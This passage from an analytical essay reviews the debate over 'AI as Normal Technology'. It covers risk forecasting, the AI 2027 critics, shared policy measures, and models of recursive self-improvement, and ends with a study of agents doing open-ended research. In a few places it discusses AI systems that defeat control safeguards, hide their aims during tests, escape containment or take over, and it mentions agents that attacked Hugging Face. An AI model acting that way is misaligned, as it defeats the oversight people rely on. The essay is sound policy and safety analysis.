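The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of all events. The logarithmic score grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. Under this score, the better forecaster gains an average of order ε on each of these events, and therefore of order ε² across all events. Luck gives individual scores a variance of about 0.1, so the average over N events has a typical error of √(0.1/N). This error must be much smaller than ε² for the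 advantage to be detectable, so N must be of order 1/ε⁴. With a floor of 1%, that is about a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it is about a trillion.

These totals assume that the forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough with the logarithmic score. No one could realistically answer that many, so the authors are still right that a forecaster could greatly exaggerate rare dangers without it showing in their record.

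They also suspect that most errors overestimate the risk. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to give a higher probability.

The authors worry about how governments would act on an inflated risk estimate. If officials multiplied the probability by the harm, even a 1% risk to billions of lives could seem to justify stopping AI development. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts such estimates with John Graunt's, which anyone could check. In 1662, he used parish records to calculate that about 36 in every 100 children born in London died before the age of six.

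#### Uncertainty in both directions

A reader commented on "AI as Normal Technology" that uncertainty "cuts both ways". The reader argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, the authors cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The reader also asked why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

I find this objection persuasive. The authors set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict freedom. But who has the burden of proof doesn't affect how large the danger is. Their argument makes a forecast of one in a million untrustworthy as well as a forecast of 10%.

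Another reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, came from an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, who argues that probabilities let people see who predicts AI progress accurately. The authors agree when the forecasts are about nearer events, such as benchmark results or economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. The two sides disagree about whether skill at those forecasts carries over to forecasting extinction.

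### Sympathisers outside computer science

Two writers reached similar conclusions in the Breakthrough Journal in November 2026. They say they have no special knowledge of AI, but they draw on careers spent separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic claims. They advise readers to examine each supposed path to catastrophe, and they expect new risks to resemble old ones more than people admit.

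Their example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which tried to rule out ways that AI could cause extinction. It ruled out nuclear war because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, but found it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough potent greenhouse gases to do so. The two writers ask why an AI able to take over factories in secret could not make more warheads. They conclude that extinction is the wrong standard, since a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would be unthinkable even if humanity survived. Their scepticism about p(doom) therefore doesn't commit them to thinking that catastrophe is unlikely.

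Sympathisers of Narayanan and Kapoor also stress that every high-profile incident has involved models in training or testing, and they compare these tests to flights of prototype aircraft. The comparison is reassuring only if a failed test is contained, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into a real company. By then, Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded that they neglected such risks, so their sympathisers are more optimistic than they are on this point.

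In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Grossman (2026) takes a darker view of AI's ordinary harms, calling them widespread and multiplying, but he sees no "digital demon" among them.

### Measures that both camps support

The joint statement in Asterisk helps more directly with the scenarios that the thesis excludes, because the AI 2027 team signed it too. Both camps would not give current AI autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions. They would require developers to disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors test systems during and after training, and strengthen protection for whistleblowers. They want governments to hire people who understand AI and to watch for companies secretly using AI to improve AI very quickly.

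Some of these measures assume that people can still control the AI they build. Others could help even if a future system would be uncontrollable, as long as they work before anyone builds or releases it.

| Measure | What it depends on | Use if people could not control a future system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping AI out of critical systems | AI being unable to take power that nobody gave it | None once the system could take control itself |
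| AI control | Safeguards that the system cannot defeat | None once the system could defeat them |
| Alignment research | Finding a method in time | Could make the system safe |
| Independent audits | Tests that detect dangerous behaviour | Could stop a release if the tests work |
| Transparency and whistleblower protection | People noticing a danger and reporting it | Could give a warning before the system exists |
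| Government expertise | Officials having the power to act | Could help officials respond to a warning |
| A watch for secret self-improvement | Early detection | Could expose the project before it finishes |
| Wider use of AI, including for defence | Defensive AI obeying its users | Little, and could give the system more access |

The two camps disagree about the second row. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to help manage AI even if alignment remains unsolved, while the AI 2027 authors expect it to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. Both sides agree that tests often miss misalignment, which weakens audits. An auditor could still check a company's precautions, such as whether its agents can reach the internet, without trusting the model's behaviour.

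The statement calls for information about rapid progress to reach the public quickly, but it does not say what a government should do if it discovers a secret project. Ordering the company to stop would probably count as extraordinary under the authors' definition, since the government would be acting on harm that had not yet happened and might need emergency powers. The authors allow such action if the justification is strong enough. Monitoring for secret self-improvement could therefore lead a government to the kind of decision they most want it to avoid, with little time to justify it.

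## Why critics think the concessions contain the main danger

Critics of the thesis accept much of what Narayanan and Kapoor concede, but conclude that the worst dangers lie in the part of the future that "AI as Normal Technology" sets aside. They reason that if AI stays normal until strong AGI exists, the history of technology in factories and hospitals describes only the safer period before then. Some critics expect that period to end within a few years. Others agree that the economy will change slowly, but do not think this makes AI safe.

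### When strong AGI might arrive

The best-known reply comes from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote AI 2027, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. In 2025 they wrote that AI would probably enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years. They think the resulting models would overturn any calculation about what AI cannot do. Even a fully accurate history of electrification would not affect this claim. Factory owners took decades to reorganise around the electric motor, but strong AGI could help redesign the factory in a way that a motor could not.

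Much therefore depends on timing, and the critics have moved their own forecasts later. When they published AI 2027 in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, while Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen both gave 2031. By the joint statement in Asterisk that November, Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. They attributed the change to events and to improvements in their forecasting model. All three agreed, though "only barely", that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

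Forecasts that slip by two to four years in seven months deserve some suspicion, although the later dates still fall within the decade that matters to the thesis. Other critics worry about earlier dates. In November 2026, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down, though he added that they might not.

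Narayanan and Kapoor argue that strong AGI will take time to arrive as well as to diffuse, because they think developers can build it only by repeatedly putting systems to work in the real world. The AI Futures Project team replies that this process takes decades only if AI remains a slow learner. Self-driving cars needed more than twenty years of development, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. The team sees no reason why AI could not eventually learn from as little data as a person does, or from less.

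In a comment on the reply, a reader who had taught adults to ride motorcycles disputed the comparison. To turn a motorcycle, a rider has to move the handlebars in a way that feels wrong, yet beginners do it without instruction and often without noticing. The reader suggested that people may already have the necessary brain circuits and only need to connect them to a new machine. If so, counting only a teenager's few months of practice ignores a long evolutionary head start. That weakens the example, but it does not show that engineers can never give machines a similar start. Because the argument is now about how machines learn, the history of electrification cannot settle it.

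#### The authors' reply about cruxes

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that Alexander misidentifies the points that decide their disagreement. In a passage that Asterisk reprinted, they say that better technical design cannot overcome the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI. In *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, they summarise one from May 2025 with the claim that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. On this view, even if Alexander proved that AI will become extremely capable, he would not have shown that it will become powerful.

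The reply works well against Alexander's defence of superintelligence, because Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that defence and still ask how the machine would gain power. Alexander and his AI Futures Project colleagues cite a 2017 spoof paper that claims to prove no machine can be larger than a human, since size might mean height, weight or volume. A jumbo jet is larger than a person, and they think a machine could be more intelligent than a person in the same rough but useful sense. They admit they are unsure how much the disagreement depends on this point.

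The reply is less successful on strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor say their thesis would fail if strong AGI arrived early, so its arrival is a crux by their own account.

### The people who adopt AI first

Alexander's team also disputes the evidence for slow diffusion. The sepsis tool that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss needed a hospital to approve it, pay for it and train its staff, whereas a doctor can consult a chatbot without anyone's approval. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Alexander, who practises medicine, says that he and a growing number of colleagues ask language models to look for problems in their treatment plans.

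These figures are good evidence that individuals can adopt AI while their institutions are still deliberating. How much people rely on AI's answers matters more to the thesis, but the figures are weaker evidence of that, since a doctor who asks AI for a second opinion can still ignore it.

In the AI 2027 scenario, most of the economy could adopt AI slowly without changing the outcome, because the important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know their own models better than anyone. The AI Futures Project also cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, more than a year earlier than in the scenario.

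Alexander and his colleagues appreciate that Narayanan and Kapoor openly exclude military AI, but they think this leaves out a central part of any arms race. The American armed forces depend on civilian companies for the most advanced AI, so a government that wants a military advantage has a reason not to restrain those companies, even when their civilian products are unsafe.

Military competition is a serious problem for the thesis, even though "AI as Normal Technology" leaves military AI out of its analysis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators to stop companies from racing carelessly, as they eventually did in meatpacking and mining. But governments may hesitate to slow down AI companies they depend on for military advantage, which was not a concern when they regulated meatpacking.

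### Should governments set speculative risks aside?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative because research might show that the true risk is zero, as further measurements did for the asteroid YR4. They think nuclear war is different because the uncertainty is mostly about how events will unfold, and further observation would not remove it. The AI Futures Project team reads this as advice to policymakers not to focus on misalignment. The team objects that the distinction is incoherent and would be a bad guide to policy even if it were coherent.

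Forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. Separately, two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. A forecaster could base an estimate on the single nuclear conflict of the past 80 years, but would abandon it at once if Vladimir Putin announced an attack on live television.

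Someone with perfect foreknowledge would put the probability of nuclear war, or of an AI catastrophe, at 0% or 100%. Everyone else lacks facts that could decide the outcome, such as whether Xi Jinping plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AI systems will behave like agents. Alexander's team accepts that AI is harder to forecast than nuclear war, but considers this a difference of degree.

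The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), accepts the distinction but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor put AI on the wrong side of it. An asteroid follows a single path, which better measurements can establish. In oliviahelens's view, AI is more like nuclear war, because its danger depends on billions of decisions about how to use it, on attempts to abuse it and on behaviour nobody designed.

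Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will erode social trust, although nobody has a precise model of how that or misalignment would happen. The AI Futures Project team finds this worry plausible and asks why misalignment should have to meet a stricter standard.

#### The lesson of COVID-19

Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project illustrate the danger of dismissing speculative risks with a column that the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on March 3, 2020. Cowen described "growthers", who extrapolated from the spread of COVID-19 in Wuhan and expected a pandemic, and "base-raters", who thought the worst scenarios unlikely because the world rarely changes that quickly. Alexander's team thinks "AI as Normal Technology" repeats the base-raters' mistake in its argument about speculative risk. By March 2020, the virus had escaped containment and global travel could carry it anywhere.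 In the team's view, governments should have acted on their best guess, since certainty might come too late.

The team acknowledges that other scares, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, came to nothing. It asks only that people not treat deep uncertainty as proof of safety.

That principle is sound, but COVID-19 is an easy case for it. In March 2020, people were already dying of the disease and anyone could plot the number of cases, so the dispute was about how far it would spread. With strong AGI, people also disagree about whether it can happen at all.

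The objection also slightly misstates Narayanan and Kapoor's position. Alexander's team admits that Narayanan and Kapoor "make no explicit recommendations" in the passage on speculative risk. Elsewhere, the two call for research to settle the question and for resilience in the meantime. The objection is stronger where preparing for superintelligence would have serious drawbacks if AI turned out to be normal, because Narayanan and Kapoor then favour the policy that suits normal AI. Their uncertainty about misalignment does not by itself justify that choice.

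### Should governments prepare for distant risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor don't say when the period they decline to forecast begins. The AI Futures Project team tried to get them to commit to a date and failed. The team guesses from their comparison with the Industrial Revolution that they might mean 50 to 100 years from now, but says it could be 25 or 200.

Alexander and his colleagues argue that people should start preparing even if the wait is that long. Many people now wish that earlier generations had built more nuclear power stations, kept the American federal debt down, prescribed fewer antibiotics and allowed more houses in big cities. They accept that more distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent, which makes early preparation less valuable but not worthless, particularly if the danger could arrive within our children's lifetimes.

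A sympathetic reviewer of the thesis in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, draws the opposite conclusion. The reviewer argues that even if superintelligence eventually becomes dangerous, anything governments do today "will turn out to have been mistargeted when the time comes". The reviewer applies this only to safety laws they consider too aggressive, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and not to laws about present harms such as deepfakes.

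Both arguments depend on how much people know about the future danger. Doctors who overprescribed antibiotics knew that bacteria could become resistant, so they also knew what to do about it. A legislator in 1800 who wanted to protect people from computers would not have known what rules to write. Strong AGI falls between these cases. Researchers can already study some of its possible dangers, such as a system that hides its aims during tests, but they do not know how engineers would build it. This partial knowledge supports research and monitoring more clearly than it supports detailed rules for machines that do not exist.

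The two camps agree on many of the less burdensome measures. The AI Futures Project team describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". The two camps disagree mostly about measures that would impose large burdens.

Alexander and his colleagues think Narayanan and Kapoor exaggerate some of those drawbacks. They expect large companies to reach dangerous capabilities before open models do, so they would rather regulate those companies, or have the United States and China agree to slow down, than ban only open models. They say this would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment. They also question whether spreading AI widely would improve resilience. After a large terrorist attack, for instance, a government could tighten financial sanctions more easily with a few big banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

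The comparison with banks is a good reply to the claim that decentralisation helps governments respond, but it does not address the separate worry about a flaw in one widely used model.

### Slow change without safety

Other critics make arguments that don't depend on strong AGI arriving soon. They can accept that AI will take decades to transform the economy and still reject Narayanan and Kapoor's case for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call this combination of views coherent.

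The political scientist Francis Fukuyama independently reached much of the economic argument in "AI as Normal Technology". In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (October 2025), he argued that a shortage of intelligence is not what holds back economic growth. He had heard an engineer at a leading AI company suggest that AGI could soon bring clean drinking water to cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replied that people already know what a good municipal water system looks like. Residents do not want to pay for it, unionised workers fear for their jobs, and businesses object to having the streets dug up. In some cities, armed gangs resell water at extortionate prices and will use violence to protect their trade.

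He also argued that inventors have to try out physical products, watch them fail and change the design, and that no amount of intelligence can fully replace this with simulation. He expected AI to bring huge productivity gains but doubted predictions that advanced economies would grow by 10% to 20% a year.

By 2026, Fukuyama was writing about AI's dangers with much more urgency. In *We Need an AI Regulator*, he called them "here and now" and said that the United States should stop debating whether to regulate AI and decide how to do it. He wrote that the country may once have wanted to let the technology develop freely, but that this could no longer define its policy.

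His earlier view of growth is compatible with this. Building a waterworks requires the cooperation of residents, workers and the finance ministry, but sabotaging one does not. The obstacles that slow AI's benefits might therefore do little to slow some of its harms.

Fukuyama's remedy is still close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. He says it was a mistake to leave trucking to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress had designed for railways, and notes that air transport later got its own specialised agencies. He wants a regulator suited to AI, and he expects the dangers to change over time. Because he is asking for ordinary government to work faster, his criticism weakens the impression that there is plenty of time more than it weakens the claim that institutions can cope.

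#### Abnormal even if slow

oliviahelens goes further. The essay accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but treats this as the wrong question. Slow adoption tells us about the institutions that adopt AI and very little about AI itself. A transformation could take decades and still be unlike any before it, because earlier technologies helped people to think and this one might do the thinking.

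The essay names biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk, since AI could help someone make one without acting on its own. Theories about how quickly workplaces adopt AI don't rule this out.

Oliviahelens also challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 predictions about forecasting and persuasion. Oliviahelens writes that language models already forecast better than the median member of the public, and that the Forecasting Research Institute's trend line shows them matching superforecasters by mid-2027. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in most one-to-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to the listener.

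The two results make it harder to assume that human ability is close to the limit. The AI Futures Project team notes that someone writing in 1980, before anyone had identified superforecasters, might have put the limit of forecasting at the level of professional pundits. Still, neither result refutes the predictions, because matching superforecasters would not mean meaningfully outperforming them, and changing someone's mind in a debate is easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

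The history of chess suggests that partnerships between people and machines may also be temporary. Garry Kasparov beat 32 chess computers at once in 1985, but lost his 1997 rematch against IBM's Deep Blue. He then promoted teams that paired a person with a computer, but by around 2013, oliviahelens writes, the person had nothing left to add. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception. oliviahelens replies that AI has also overtaken people at predicting the structure of proteins, where people were limited by more than slow calculation.

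Still, oliviahelens thinks some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct. Resilience could be even more important if AI is abnormal.

Proving that AI is abnormal would not prove that it is likely to kill everyone, and a person can accept rapid progress without fearing extinction. The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan has argued that AGI may already exist. But in September 2026 he told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that the existential danger from AI was "a made-up risk", about as worrying as an alien invasion. He considered biological warfare a real risk.

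### How much of the danger lies outside the thesis

The thesis could be right about the most likely future and still leave out most of the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has an 80% chance of staying normal, and that the chance of catastrophe is 0.5% if it does and 10% if it does not. The total risk of catastrophe would then be 2.4%, of which 2 percentage points come from the case where AI does not stay normal.

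Total risk = P(normal) × P(catastrophe if normal) + P(not normal) × P(catastrophe if not normal)

Total risk = 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004 + 0.02 = 0.024

The total is 2.4%, and about 83% of it comes from the futures in which the thesis is wrong. The total depends heavily on how likely those futures are.

| Chance that AI is not normal | Risk if normal, weighted | Risk if not normal, weighted | Total risk | Share outside the thesis |
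| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.40% | 2.00% | 2.40% | 83% |
| 4.8% | 0.48% | 0.48% | 0.95% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.50% | 0.10% | 0.60% | 17% |

In this example, catastrophe is twenty times as likely if AI is not normal as if it is. The two possibilities therefore contribute equally to the total risk of catastrophe if AI is twenty times as likely to be normal as not. The chance that AI is not normal is then 1 in 21, or about 4.8%.

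The probability that AI is not normal affects which policies a government should put first. If it is 20%, a policy that halved the danger in a normal world would cut the total danger by 0.2 percentage points, while one that halved the danger in an abnormal world would cut the total by 1 percentage point. If it is 1%, the first policy would reduce the total danger about five times as much as the second.

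Narayanan and Kapoor would object that no record of similar events and no reliable model supports any of these inputs, so the calculation only makes guesses look precise. They are right that nobody should quote the 2.4% as an estimate. But a government that refuses to use numbers still has to decide how much to spend preparing for each kind of future, and that decision implies a view of how likely and how dangerous each one is.

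The chance of catastrophe in an abnormal world matters just as much. If it were 1% rather than 10%, the total in the first row would fall to 0.6%, and only a third of it would lie outside the thesis. Someone might defend the lower figure by arguing that people could control strong AGI, which AI 2027 questions. That argument can't come from the thesis, which doesn't cover strong AGI.

The calculation is consistent with the median forecast in "AI as Normal Technology", since even the first row gives AI an 80% chance of being normal. An argument that strong AGI might come soon does not refute the thesis until strong AGI arrives or the evidence for it becomes much stronger, but it does show that the thesis is a poor reason to stop worrying.

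Other criticisms would damage the thesis even if strong AGI never arrived. Military competition could weaken the regulators the thesis depends on, AI could outperform the best human forecasters, and people could rely on it for consequential work much sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. An official planning job training for the next ten years could reasonably start from their median forecast, but would need to follow the evidence on these developments. The median forecast would be a poor starting point for deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, because that decision depends on the futures the forecast leaves out.

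## Whether AI that improves AI would break the limits the thesis relies on

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the most direct route to strong AGI within a decade, because it would speed up the research needed to build it. The AI Futures Project team puts RSI at the centre of its forecast, but Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it in their April 2025 essay. They explained why that September, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They do not think RSI will lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on powerful AI lie outside AI systems, and no system can remove those limits by improving its own technical design. In a footnote to the same passage, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved".

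The passage and its footnote are consistent. The authors predict in the passage what would follow from self-improvement, and in the footnote they compare their chance of being wrong with and without it. Suppose, for illustration, that self-improvement has a 20% chance of happening, and that the thesis is wrong 30% of the time if it happens and 5% of the time if it doesn't. The authors would have a 10% chance of being wrong overall. News that a company had achieved self-improvement would triple that to 30%, but they would still be more likely right than wrong.

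They wrote in the guide that AI researchers are nowhere close to self-improvement, that they keep finding more unsolved problems in its way, and that the field may be unusually bad at finding new paradigms. If a company achieved self-improvement soon, they would also have misjudged how AI research works, and readers would have reason to doubt their other claims about the field.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how much the news should change anyone's estimate. They do say self-improvement is not a crux for them, meaning their conclusion doesn't depend on it. That is consistent with an estimate rising from 10% to 30%, but not from 10% to 90%. A year later, Narayanan said that "full" self-improvement is where the balance of human agency can break, which suggests a larger shift.

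It may also be hard to tell when anyone has achieved recursive self-improvement. "AI as Normal Technology" points out that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and it expects automation to increase gradually rather than all at once. The AI Futures Project team agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but replies that continuous change can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest. The dispute is therefore about how fast the change would be, which depends on what would slow the research down.

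### Bottlenecks on building and on deploying

The authors write of bottlenecks to "building and deploying" powerful AI. A hospital's caution or the need for a regulator's approval slows deployment. Shortages of chips, electricity or data slow building, and so does the time it takes to train a model. A company that uses AI for its own research can avoid most of the obstacles to deployment, so the case against rapid acceleration inside the company depends on the obstacles to building.

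Better technical design can ease some external bottlenecks. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that the computation needed to match the early language model GPT-2 on a basic measure of text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A company short of chips can do more with those it has. "AI as Normal Technology" overstates its case if it means that better design cannot ease any external bottleneck.

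Other bottlenecks are harder to overcome. Chip factories take years to build, and a large training run can take three months or more. Politics can also be an obstacle. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Software that improves itself would not directly remove any of these bottlenecks, although it could reduce the number of data centres a company needs.

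### What the slowest work does to the total

The two camps agree in Asterisk that when AI automates part of the research process, something else becomes the bottleneck, so that research speeds up but not dramatically. Engineers know the arithmetic behind this as Amdahl's law. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

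Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can do 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could never run more than 5 times as fast.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | If AI is 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
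| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, now produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck.

The table supports "AI as Normal Technology" while the automated share of research stays near 80%. The paper's critics care so much about the remainder because going from 80% to 99% raises the ceiling from 5 to 100. A forecaster who extrapolated from the modest effects of automating most research could badly underestimate the effect of automating nearly all of it.

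The law also assumes that the remaining work takes as long as it did before. If AI takes over coding, a company can move its programmers to code review, and if they can divide that work among themselves, the project will speed up by more than the law's limit. But extra people don't shorten some kinds of work, such as waiting for a training run to finish.

Nobody knows how hard it will be to automate the remaining parts of AI research. Eli Lifland of AI 2027 wrote in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts that everyone agrees full automation takes skills besides coding. Some people expect AI that can code to help build AI with the missing skills, or expect coding skill to carry over to most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those skills to be hard to automate.

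### When progress would feed on itself

Amdahl's law describes a single speed-up. Self-improvement would be a loop, in which each advance makes the next one quicker, and a loop can speed up or run down. Economists model it with an equation that Charles Jones developed in the 1990s for research in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

Here R is research effort and A is algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less computation to reach a given level of AI capability. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the field advances.

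Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(−β) × R^λ. If human researchers do all the work and their number stays the same, R is fixed, and growth slows whenever β is above zero. This roughly matches the history of agriculture and computer chips, where steady progress has required more and more researchers.

Suppose that AI does all the research, and that research effort rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If λ exceeds β by 0.5, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 41%. When the first doubling takes a year, the next takes about eight and a half months and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into about three years and five months, so in practice some other limit would have to slow growth before then. If λ falls short of β by 0.5, the doublings take 12 months,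 then 17, then 24, and progress keeps slowing even though AI is doing all the research.

Cunningham and colleagues show that progress could slow down even under full automation, so an "intelligence explosion" might not happen. This corrects a famous argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design better machines, and that such an explosion would unquestionably follow.

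The feedback condition also assumes that research effort keeps pace with A. Effort will fall behind if people still do an essential part of the work, or if experiments require more computation as models grow. Amdahl's ceiling and the feedback condition together imply that the loop cannot gather much speed until AI does nearly all the research, and may not even then.

### Which numbers are measured and which are guessed

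Cunningham, an economist at the evaluation group METR, and his colleagues tried to quantify a fuller version of this condition. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to that score. They assumed that efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year, which makes λ equal to β. Research effort then has to triple for every 7 points for progress to sustain itself, so each point has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

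Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself. They add that the gain per point has probably been rising.

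| Quantity | Value | How good the evidence is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 3 times for basic training; 3.5 or 10 times for the whole development process | Estimates from published models, with poor data since 2024 |
| Yearly growth in staff at leading companies | 2 to 3 times | Headcounts, which don't separate researchers from other employees |
| Yearly growth in computing for experiments | About 3.3 times | Inferred from the total supply of AI chips |
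| Computing that companies spend on running AI researchers | Unknown | Almost no published data |
| Ratio of λ to β | About 1 | Inferred from the growth rates above |
| Points gained when efficiency triples | About 7 | Estimated from benchmark scores, assuming that better methods work like extra computing |
| Extra research productivity for each point | About 9% | Guessed from what staff say about themselves |

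The conclusion depends on how fast efficiency is rising, which is disputed. If it rises tenfold a year, as one estimate in the table suggests, research yields about twice as much as Cunningham and colleagues assumed. The threshold would then fall to about 7% a point, below their estimate of 9%, and the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. Any growth in research effort that they could not count would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months.

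The AI 2027 team also has trouble measuring how much AI currently speeds up AI research. Lifland said on Second Thoughts that the team's figure was "more of an educated guess", because nobody can observe the speedup directly. The team has since lowered its estimate for early 2025, so its forecast now starts from a smaller speedup.

#### A warning from inside and outside the companies

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that governments should prepare urgently in case years of AI progress happen within months. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

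They name four things that could prevent it: new ideas get harder to find; experiments need computing power and training needs data; some tasks may resist automation; and some processes, such as long training runs, take time.

They are most confident about the first. They cite a study that estimated the ratio of λ to β at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

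Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a big "if". They call the evidence on computing power mixed. If experiments must grow with the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. Researchers can already learn something about large models from very small ones, but nobody knows how much they will be able to learn this way. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold progress back, and no good data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

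Research by Hans Gundlach and others, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, gives another reason to think that computing power matters. They found that training methods have improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. If many of the best ideas work only at larger scales, a company that couldn't get more chips would eventually stop benefiting from new ideas, however many it had. But researchers may have found ideas of this kind because companies kept buying more chips, and would find other kinds if companies could no longer do so.

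Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, and think newer systems are probably approaching it. Their source for this is the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation. "AI as Normal Technology" expresses confidence that self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence. The two papers make that confidence look premature, but they don't show that it is wrong. They also identify information that would settle much of the question, namely how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI. The companies have this information but have not published it.

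### What agents do with an open question

AI agents do very well on research tasks that a computer can score, such as training a small model faster. But research also involves deciding what to try, what would count as evidence and when to give up, and this is the weakest step in using AI to improve AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), including Narayanan, looked for a way to test how well agents make these decisions.

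They took the central question of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for analysing tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credits for computing and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

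They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers. But the agents tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, dropped them on weak evidence and settled for dull negative results. One agent planned to explore for about 42 hours but committed to a method after five. An AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

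Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software. The model used up the $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes, but it found better data.

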